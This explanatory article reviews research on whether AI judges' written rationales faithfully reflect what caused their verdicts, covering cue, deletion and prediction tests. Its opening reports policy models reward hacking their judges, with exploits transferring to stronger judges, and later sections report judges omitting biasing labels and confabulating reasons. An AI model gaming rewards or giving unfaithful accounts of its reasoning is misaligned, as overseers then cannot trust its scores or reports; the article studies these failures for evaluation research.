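The differences appeared when the judges' scores were used as rewards to train other models. Models trained with non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from their own judge, usually up to the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. They had learned to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b as well.

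A fixed test can miss this difference because it measures errors on typical answers, while training pushes a model toward the answers a judge overrates. A judge that is wrong on one answer in a hundred may do very well on the test but become unreliable once a model learns to produce only that kind of answer.

However, the reasoning judges did not produce genuinely good models either. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a model with very high scores, they found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges. The same tactics also worked on gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, and on GPT-4.1, a judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. On that benchmark, the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing. The gold standard's high scores therefore show that the reasoning judges imitated it closely, including some of its faults.

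Reasoning alone was also not enough to prevent the reward hacking seen with non-reasoning judges. Reasoning judges that had never seen gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning scored 85.1 and 86.0 on the fixed test, but training with them led to the same reward hacking. So did training with a non-reasoning judge that received grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b, although it scored 89.7 on that test, higher than any reasoning judge.

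## What it takes for a rationale to explain a verdict

A rationale can be faithful, plausible or sound, whether the judge writes it before or after the verdict. It is faithful if it names what caused the verdict, plausible if it convinces a reader, and sound if it gives good reasons for the verdict, even if those reasons didn't cause it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones and point out that an explanation can be either without being the other. Soundness differs from both. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that a plausible and objectively correct explanation is still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way.

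Take the question of why bread rises, where answer A credits gas from the yeast and answer B credits flour expanding in the heat. Suppose the judge always picks the answer it sees first. Each of these rationales has one property and lacks the other two:

| Property | Verdict | Rationale | Why only this property holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A | "A came first." | This is the cause, but it is no reason to think A is better, and it will convince nobody. |
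| Plausible | B | "Solids expand when heated, and an oven heats the flour." | It sounds like physics, but it doesn't explain the rising and didn't move the verdict. |
| Sound | A | "C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂" | The formula correctly shows how yeast makes gas, but it means nothing to most readers and didn't move the verdict. |

Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg. If the answers' positions and an error in answer B both influenced the verdict, a rationale that mentions only the error is partly faithful.

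### The argument against verdict-first rationales

One judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) asks for a true-or-false verdict followed by a brief justification. With ordinary decoding, the judge fixes its verdict before it writes any of the justification, so the justification cannot have produced the verdict.

A rationale written after the verdict can still carry information about what caused it. An accident investigator writes a report after the crash and can still get the cause right, given enough information about it. A language model has two possible sources of information about what caused its verdict.

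One source a judge can use when writing its rationale is its own earlier computation. Each layer of the network computes intermediate results for every token, and the software stores some of them for use in processing later tokens. The judge can therefore draw on results that also went into the verdict. This access is only partial. *Information flow in transformers* explains that a value computed in one part of the network is available only to some later operations. The output of the top layer, which sets the verdict's probabilities, reaches later tokens only through the verdict.

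The other source is the prompt, which still contains both answers. If an arithmetic error in answer B counted against it, the model can find the same error again while writing the rationale. The error then contributes to both the verdict and the rationale, so the rationale can be right even if it uses nothing stored from when the model gave its verdict.

### Can later text use earlier internal states?

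Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models. In one experiment, the model was asked what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. Asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) at a point before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect.

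The visible text was the same each time, so the model's answer depended on its internal state from before the reply. But when the model answered that it had intended the word "bread", it also gave a made-up explanation for the choice. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the states Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had stored for an earlier turn, then stopped interfering and asked the model whether anyone had planted one. Planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the question was plain, although the middle layers showed a clear signal. When the prompt also explained how a model could read its earlier states, planting a concept raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same explanation made Llama 3.3 70B worse at the task.

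These experiments used planted concepts rather than verdicts. They show that stored information can affect later text, but a judge's rationale may still omit it.

### A shared representation behind judgments

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) provides evidence that one internal state can shape both a verdict and its rationale. The researchers had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose statements on disputed topics, and found the direction in which its activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice.

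Steering the model by pushing its activations along the same direction also changed whether it rated news headlines as positive or negative. The direction lined up almost perfectly with one that separated true from false statements about the order of the alphabet. The model therefore seems to represent "good" and "true" largely on one scale. Lu and colleagues found such a scale in all eight instruction-tuned models they tested.

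Steering changed the reasons as well as the answers. To support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, steering towards "no" made it list differences between them, and steering towards "yes" made it cite their taxonomic relationship. So a rationale can contain only true statements and still leave out the cause of the answer, which here was the researchers' steering.

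This supports the premise that the verdict and the rationale can have a common internal cause. It also suggests that the rationale may reveal little about that cause, since the reasons matched the direction of the steering but contained no sign of its source. The evidence is indirect for judges that give the verdict first. The steering apparently acted on the whole text, so it may have affected the rationale directly, and the reasons analyzed came from runs in which the model reasoned before answering. The tasks also involved opinions, sentiment and facts, not scoring answers.

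### Why reasoning first is no guarantee

Reasoning written before a verdict may or may not cause it. If the verdict was already determined before the model wrote the reasoning, the reasoning may only be a justification for it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such cases in five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the final answer from the model's activations, and applied it just before the reasoning began. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for statements about sport. For logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, it was 0.69 to 0.88.

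Steering the models along the probe's direction often flipped the answer. The models then wrote reasoning to support the new answer, in one case claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But reasoning could still change an early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task.

On harder problems, the answer may not exist before the reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B multi-step puzzles with several candidate answers. Their probe identified the final answer no better than chance before the reasoning, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion.

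They also found that a probe may detect the word the model is about to write rather than its decision. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time. This is less of a problem for Cox and colleagues, who probed before any reasoning and changed answers by steering.

Whether a judge's written reasoning can reflect how it reached its verdict probably depends on how much it has to work out. The judge has probably reached its verdict before writing if it only has to recall which metal oxide makes Mars red, but probably not if it has to count how many times 7 divides 50 factorial.

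### How people explain their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain such choices by asking what would plausibly cause them, without consulting any memory of the process. If so, an outsider should explain the choice just as well. They report an experiment in which women read a job application whose details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not read the application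 guessed the same effects. The table shows correlations:

| Rating | Participants' estimates and true effects | Participants' estimates and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants and outsiders gave similar explanations, whether or not the explanations were right. Participants' explanations were accurate for intelligence, but so were the outsiders', with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

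They acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies don't prove people can never report their mental processes accurately. The studies also don't show how language models work. But a model trained on human writing has learned many plausible reasons for preferring one thing to another, so the comparison with an outsider is just as useful when the judge is a model.

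### Two thought experiments

Suppose we give a judge the same text as both answer A and answer B and force it to choose. It replies, "A. It explains the role of yeast more clearly." We can tell without looking inside the model that this rationale is unfaithful. The texts are identical, so a difference in clarity can't have caused the verdict. The verdict must have come from the answer's position, its label or chance.

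In a related experiment, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) told models to secretly choose one of ten options. Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no particular choice existed yet. Once an option picked by random sampling appeared in the text, the model's later preference matched it about 99% of the time. Its explanations matched it too, although there had been no earlier reason for the choice.

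Some judges will even defend a verdict they didn't give. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six did in 4% to 33% of cases. When the first reply was a label without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the fifteen models showed a clear increase. Human annotators did worse than most of the models, failing to notice 91% of such swaps.

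The identical answers prove that a judge can produce a rationale with no basis in the texts. But we can't infer from them how often this happens with ordinary pairs, which have real differences to mention.

Now suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and A is both longer and more accurate. The judge picks A and writes that A is more accurate. The verdict is right, and the rationale is plausible and sound, but it is unfaithful. Nothing in the text of this one case can reveal that, because a judge moved by accuracy could have written exactly the same thing. The two judges differ only on a new pair:

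| Pair | Judge moved by accuracy | Judge moved by length |
|---|---|---|
| A is longer and more accurate | A | A |
| A is more accurate, B is longer | A | B |

A test of faithfulness therefore has to change what the judge sees.

### Changing a cue

The most direct test is to change only a cue, such as a label naming the author, as researchers do to detect bias. If the verdict changes by more than it does between repeat runs, the cue affected it, and a faithful rationale has to mention the cue. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models relied on hidden cues without mentioning them.

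A single change to the input can reveal a lot about why a model gave an answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

However, a faithful judge doesn't have to mention a cue every time. Suppose a judge picks A on 50 of 100 pairs without a label and on 70 with it. If the label never turns a verdict against A, 20 of the 70 verdicts for A depended on it. A faithful judge should name the label as decisive in those 20 cases, or 29% of the 70.

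In a word-association experiment, Nisbett and Wilson similarly divided the number of people who reported that a cue had influenced them by the estimated number it had influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244% across eight words, so for some words many more people reported an influence than were estimated to have experienced one. A judge that mentions the label in every rationale would appear honest if we looked only at cases where the label changed the verdict, so the test also needs cases where the label is present but doesn't change it.

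### Deleting the cited content

If the rationale for preferring answer A is that it names the gas that makes dough rise, we can delete that detail and ask the judge to compare the answers again. If the judge still prefers A just as strongly, the detail probably didn't affect the original verdict.

This test can be wrong in both directions. If A had two advantages and either was enough to win, deleting one leaves the verdict unchanged even if both influenced it. The effect may still show in the judge's probabilities, for example as a drop from 0.95 to 0.80. Deletion also shortens the answer, so a judge influenced only by length may change its verdict and make a false rationale look faithful. A fair comparison is to delete a passage of the same length that the rationale doesn't mention.

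### Predicting new verdicts

A faithful rationale should also help a reader predict what the judge will do next. In this test, one reader sees a case and its verdict, another also sees the rationale, and both predict the verdict on a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as

*G* = (*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *a*<sub>without</sub>),

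where *a* is the share of correct predictions with or without the rationale. If the rationale raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, *G* is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

The new cases have to be chosen with care. In the length example, the rationale "A is more accurate" predicts the judge's verdicts perfectly as long as the more accurate answer is always longer. It fails only on pairs where the more accurate answer is not the longer one.

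Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and used other models as the readers. The explanations gave the readers 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, which is strong evidence against the claim that explanations carry no information about causes. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every reader. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women and cited a principle of not taking action, but it chose to swerve when the men and women swapped places.

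The team also made the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson call for, by replacing each explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. The replacements gave 88% to 95% as much benefit as the models' own explanations, so an outsider could provide most of their value. The models' own explanations kept an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of *G*, which appeared in all five model families. In most families, this advantage could come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models. The order of answer and explanation varied at random, so the result doesn't isolate verdict-first rationales. None of the tasks involved judging another model's answers.

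## Tests of whether rationales match what moved the judge

Researchers test judges' rationales in three main ways. They change a cue and see whether the rationale mentions it, delete the content that a model names as important, or compare the judge's reasons with reasons that people gave. Only the first two test faithfulness, since the third tests whether the reasons are good.

### Labels on near-identical summaries

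In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should win. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

Each judge saw the pairs without labels, with "true" labels (summary 1 from a language model, summary 2 from a traditional program), with those labels swapped, and with meaningless labels. In a fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict under swapped labels and could revise it after the researchers revealed the "true" ones. In most pairs, a language model had written both summaries, so the "true" label on summary 2 was wrong.

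The team compared three protocols. The direct judge gave a verdict and then explained it in two to four sentences. A "structured reasoning" prompt added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, backed by quotations. It could not edit these notes afterwards, and it had to score both summaries from the notes alone and add up the scores to reach a verdict. The ranges cover the five models:

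| Protocol | Ties without labels | Verdicts changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 76–85% |
| Structured reasoning | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 5–22% |

The study gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs the sampling error is at most about 3 points, which is too small to explain the main contrast. It is less clear what the figures mean.

The zero in the first row may not show whether direct judges can recognise equal summaries. Their printed prompt lists "Tie" as a permitted verdict, but according to the appendix they could not abstain. The structured prompt differs from the direct one in little more than a sentence naming the criteria, which is unlikely on its own to raise ties from 0% to over 70%. The printed structured prompt also asks for the verdict before the explanation, so if the team ran it as printed, the second row describes another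 direct judge.

In the evidence-first protocol, ties come partly from the arithmetic, because two paraphrases scored from 0 to 5 on the same criteria can easily get the same total. A tie is the right verdict for paraphrases, but a judge that always declared a tie would do even better on both measures. The protocol therefore has to reliably pick the better answer when there is one. The judge can also still see the labels that serve as the cue while it collects its quotations.

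### Trust in labels, or a lean to one side?

The raw counts show how often each direct judge chose summary 1 out of 1,000 pairs:

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

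A judge that trusted the labels and preferred language-model summaries would choose summary 1 under the true labels and summary 2 under the swapped ones. None of the five judges did this. Swapping the labels lowered summary 1's share by 20 points for Gemma and 10 for Llama, and did not lower it for the other three. Even meaningless labels pushed four judges towards summary 1, and Qwen towards summary 2. When a judge would otherwise be evenly split, the presence of labels seems to push it towards one summary, largely regardless of their content.

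The counts also cast doubt on the most striking result, that 76–85% of verdicts changed after the reveal. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under the true labels and every time under the swapped ones. If their verdicts depended only on the labels, replacing one set with the other would not have changed them, yet 76% and 82% changed. The correction itself is a likelier cause, since a model told that its information was wrong may treat this as a hint to change its answer. Asking the judge again with the same labels would have tested this.

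Evidence-first judges changed their verdicts much less often after the correction, and not only because they had few preferences to reverse. Under swapped labels, Gemma gave only 77 verdicts that were not ties. If the reveal test used all 1,000 pairs, Gemma's 22% change rate means about 220 verdicts changed, so at least 143 ties became preferences. Llama's change rate was only 5%.

The team also measured how far the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a vector and computed

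δ = (1 − cos)/2,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Identical explanations have a distance of 0. The average was 0.75 to 0.81, which Tapwal and colleagues read as substantial rewriting. But ordinary rewording also increases the distance, and they give no figure for how much explanations vary when nothing relevant changes. The values are odd too. A distance of 0.78 requires a cosine of −0.56, which would make the explanations more opposite than alike, although both describe the same pair. In a later experiment the same measure gave 0.14 to 0.18 for direct judges. The higher figure may really be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the team also defines.

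In that later experiment, the team padded one summary with redundant text, which moved 4% to 11% of the direct judges' outcomes towards it. But 30% to 55% of the rationales used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail. A more confident tone moved outcomes by the same amount, and 48% to 67% of rationales fitted it. The rationales therefore echoed a cue far more often than the cue changed an outcome. When judges gave evidence first, padding moved at most 2% of outcomes, and 15% to 26% of rationales echoed it.

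### How often judges mention a cue

A more direct test is to count how many rationales mention the cue that moved the judge. *The Silent Judge* labelled answers as written in 1950 or 2025, in addition to using the authorship labels described earlier. On everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it carried the newer date and 42% when it carried the older one, so the dates changed the choice in at least 30 of the 100 comparisons. Across all conditions, about 3,400 judgments in total, no rationale mentioned a date or a source. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so these were verdict-first rationales.

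*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study involving three of the same researchers, used the same output order. It tested six judges with labels for source, date and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On average, 10% of rationales mentioned the label on factual questions and 2% on creative writing.

These averages include rationales for verdicts that the label didn't affect. The study doesn't report the rate among verdicts that changed, but its figures set an upper limit on it. If swapping the labels shifts a share *V* of the choices, at least that share of verdicts must have changed. If the judge mentions the label in a share *M* of all rationales, then at most *M*/*V* of the changed verdicts came with a mention. These are the results for creative writing when one author was labelled educated and the other uneducated:

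| Judge | Shift in choices (*V*) | Rationales mentioning the label (*M*) | Most that could mention it when it mattered (*M*/*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 1.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19% | 3.0% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 5.5% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 13.0% | 18% |

A faithful judge might not need to mention the label in every rationale, because it could have reached one of its two verdicts on a pair without any label. Allowing for this doubles the limits, to at most 38%. So all six judges left the label out of most of the rationales where it had changed the verdict.

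On factual questions, two judges mentioned labels much more often. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales and education in 76%, while Gemma mentioned the date in 46% and education in 58%. Swapping the dates shifted Qwen3's choices by 32 points and Gemma's by 37. These shifts are smaller than the rates at which the judges mentioned the date, so both could have mentioned it in every case where it affected their choice.

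But rationales that often mention a factor can still be unfaithful. On the same questions, 46% of Qwen3's rationales and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the authors' ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen3's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0.

The prompt's wording, "a brief explanation of why this response is better", encourages a judge to list the answer's merits rather than everything that influenced the choice. The omissions therefore don't show that the judges were hiding anything, but they do mean that a reader can't detect this kind of bias from an ordinary rationale. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for the newest models.

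Judges seem more likely to mention a cue that sounds like a good reason. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges acknowledged favouring answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not acknowledge favouring an answer because they had been told it was a refined version. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

Professional judges may also leave some of what influenced them out of their explanations. *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT's decisions in a mock criminal appeal with those of human judges and law students from earlier experiments. The human judges' decisions apparently depended partly on how sympathetic the defendant was, but none of the quoted explanations from any group mentioned sympathy. Three human judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons that pointed towards upholding it.

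Similar omissions occur when models reason before answering. As *The Silent Judge* recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models biased towards an answer wrote step-by-step reasoning for it without mentioning the source of the bias. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found models rationalizing answers after the fact, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often followed a planted hint but rarely acknowledged it.

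### Deleting what the model calls important

Deletion tests check whether the things a model names in its rationale had any effect, whereas cue tests find what the rationale omits. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024), an early example outside judging, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues asked models which words in a text mattered most for its classification, masked those words, and counted how often the label changed.

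For comparison, they masked words chosen by attribution methods, which estimate each word's influence from the network's internal computation. A gradient method, for instance, measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed in models fine-tuned for each task. The first task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the second is to infer a medical occupation from a short biography.

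| Task and model | Words the model named | Best attribution method | Random words | Words people chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, Mistral-7B | 16 | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama-2-7B | 33 | 47 | 27 | 50 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama-3-8B | 22 | 46 | 28 | 51 |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | 9 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Biographies, Llama-2-7B | 14 | 17 | 5 | 20 |
| Biographies, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 19 | 1 | 22 |

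On sentence pairs, masking the words that Mistral and Llama-3 named changed fewer labels than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer to mask. On biographies, the words they named affected the label far more than random ones did. The models' reports therefore contained some information about what affected the label, but in every case less than the best attribution method provided.

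Before fine-tuning, the test often didn't work. On two of the three tasks, Mistral and Llama-2 were so biased towards particular labels that masking the entire text changed fewer than 2% of the labels they assigned. The same could happen with a judge that nearly always picks the first answer, because deleting the advantage it cites, or anything else, would leave its verdict unchanged.

### SHAP and the grading of teaching

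SHAP is an attribution method that can give credit to two items that do the same job, which deleting one at a time can't. It estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. It considers every order in which the parts of a text could be added and averages how much the score changes when a given part arrives. For sentence *i* in a text of *n* sentences, the value is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)],

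where *S* runs over all sets of the other sentences, |*S*| is the number of sentences in the set, and *f* is the score.

Suppose a text scores 4 without either of two sentences and 5 with one or both of them. SHAP gives each sentence a value of 0.5, the average of the 1 point it adds when it is included first and the 0 points it adds when it is included second. The two values add up to the 1 point that the sentences contribute together.

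In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with language models' own reports. Nine general models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 in 1,230 transcript segments from mathematics lessons. When prompted separately, each model listed the ten sentences that mattered most. The team ran SHAP on eight much smaller models, such as BERT, which they had trained for the same task.

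The language models' lists and the SHAP lists shared only one or two sentences out of ten. But the SHAP lists covered what influenced the small models, not the language models, and the two kinds of model could rely on different sentences. The low overlap is therefore not evidence that the language models misreported what influenced them.

The deletion test is more relevant because each model rescored the transcripts after the sentences chosen for it were removed. The team removed the ten sentences one by one, without restoring any, and averaged the changes in score, so the total change is ten times the average. For Qwen3 235B, the average drop was 0.0388, or 0.39 points in total on the seven-point scale. Removing random sentences of similar length raised its score by 0.04. Mistral Small's score fell by only 0.03 points without its chosen sentences and by 0.02 without random ones. Qwen's list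 therefore identified sentences that affected its scores, while Mistral's seems to have been nearly useless.

These averages may understate the effects, because removing some sentences lowers the score and removing others raises it. These changes cancel out within a transcript and across the whole set.

The main comparison doesn't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' reports. The average change per sentence was 0.018 for the eight small models with SHAP and 0.017 for the nine language models with their own lists. The small models were also hard to explain, because even the best was about as accurate as guessing the same score every time, and its scores varied very little.

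The team also tested each group of models with the other list. Removing the sentences chosen by the language models affected the small models less than removing those chosen by SHAP, as expected, because SHAP had been run on the small models. The reverse test is more informative. Removing SHAP's top-ranked sentence often shifted a language model's score at once, which suggests that the language models' own lists missed some influential sentences. Running SHAP on the language models themselves would be a fairer test.

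### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Other studies ask whether judges give the same reasons as people. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started from human comparisons with written explanations and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. They tested 19 models, which had to list five reasons before giving a verdict. Another model matched these reasons to the human ones, using each at most once. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human reasons that the judge also found:

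RC = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>k</sub> *S*<sub>k</sub>/*H*<sub>k</sub>,

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *H*<sub>k</sub> is the number of human reasons in comparison *k*, and *S*<sub>k</sub> is the total score for the matches.

One example compares two sets of adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters per advert. The human expert preferred set B and gave four reasons: set A never names the game, uses hashtags and breaks the length limit, while set B leaves out the required idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of the four reasons, including the broken limit. o3-mini found none, and praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that reads "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of the adverts.

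Across the benchmark the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached only about 0.4. The design partly limits that score, because some comparisons have six or seven human reasons and the judge could list only five. The paper also doesn't report how often two people give the same reasons, so 0.4 may be closer to human performance than it looks.

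The paper's results don't show deception, or even unfaithfulness, though it calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". If the emoji did sway o3-mini, the rationale that cited it was faithful, even though the emoji was a bad reason for the verdict.

Planted errors give a clearer reference than human reasons because the researchers know which flaw makes one answer worse. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted a single error into one of two answers and checked whether judges that chose correctly also identified the error. On hard pairs, the share of correct choices in which the judge identified it ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The confidence intervals are very wide (11% to 78% for Flash, for example), and the percentages are consistent with samples of only 4 to 13 rationales per judge. The ranking of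 the judges is therefore unreliable, but some correct verdicts did come with explanations that missed the error.

Wrong verdicts can come with convincing rationales too. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared answers in seven languages and wrote a rationale before each verdict. In a smaller test covering English, Norwegian and Urdu, people read only the rationale and said which verdict it supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers chose the judge's verdict for 87% of the rationales and the human label for 2%. For most of the rest, they couldn't tell.

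A rationale that clearly supports its verdict is therefore little evidence that the verdict is right. The verdicts counted as wrong disagreed with one annotator, whose work a second person reviewed, so some may have been defensible. However, rationales for wrong verdicts covered less of the human reasoning, 21% to 23% by an automatic measure, compared with 36% to 39% for correct ones, though a user can't make that comparison without the human reasons.

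### What a user can do with a rationale

A rationale is most useful as a list of claims to check. A user can verify "Set A breaks the 100-character limit" in seconds, and if it is true, it supports the verdict whether or not the judge relied on it. The user can hardly test a claim like "Set B is clearer". Some true claims are irrelevant, such as o3-mini's remark that B's heading mentions the limit, because the user still has to count the characters.

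A false claim in the rationale removes one reason to accept the verdict, but the verdict may still be right. If the rationale argues for the losing answer, the user should compare the answers again.

A rationale is not a reliable record of what caused the verdict. To find the cause, users have to change the input and run the judge again, for example with the author's name or the padding removed.
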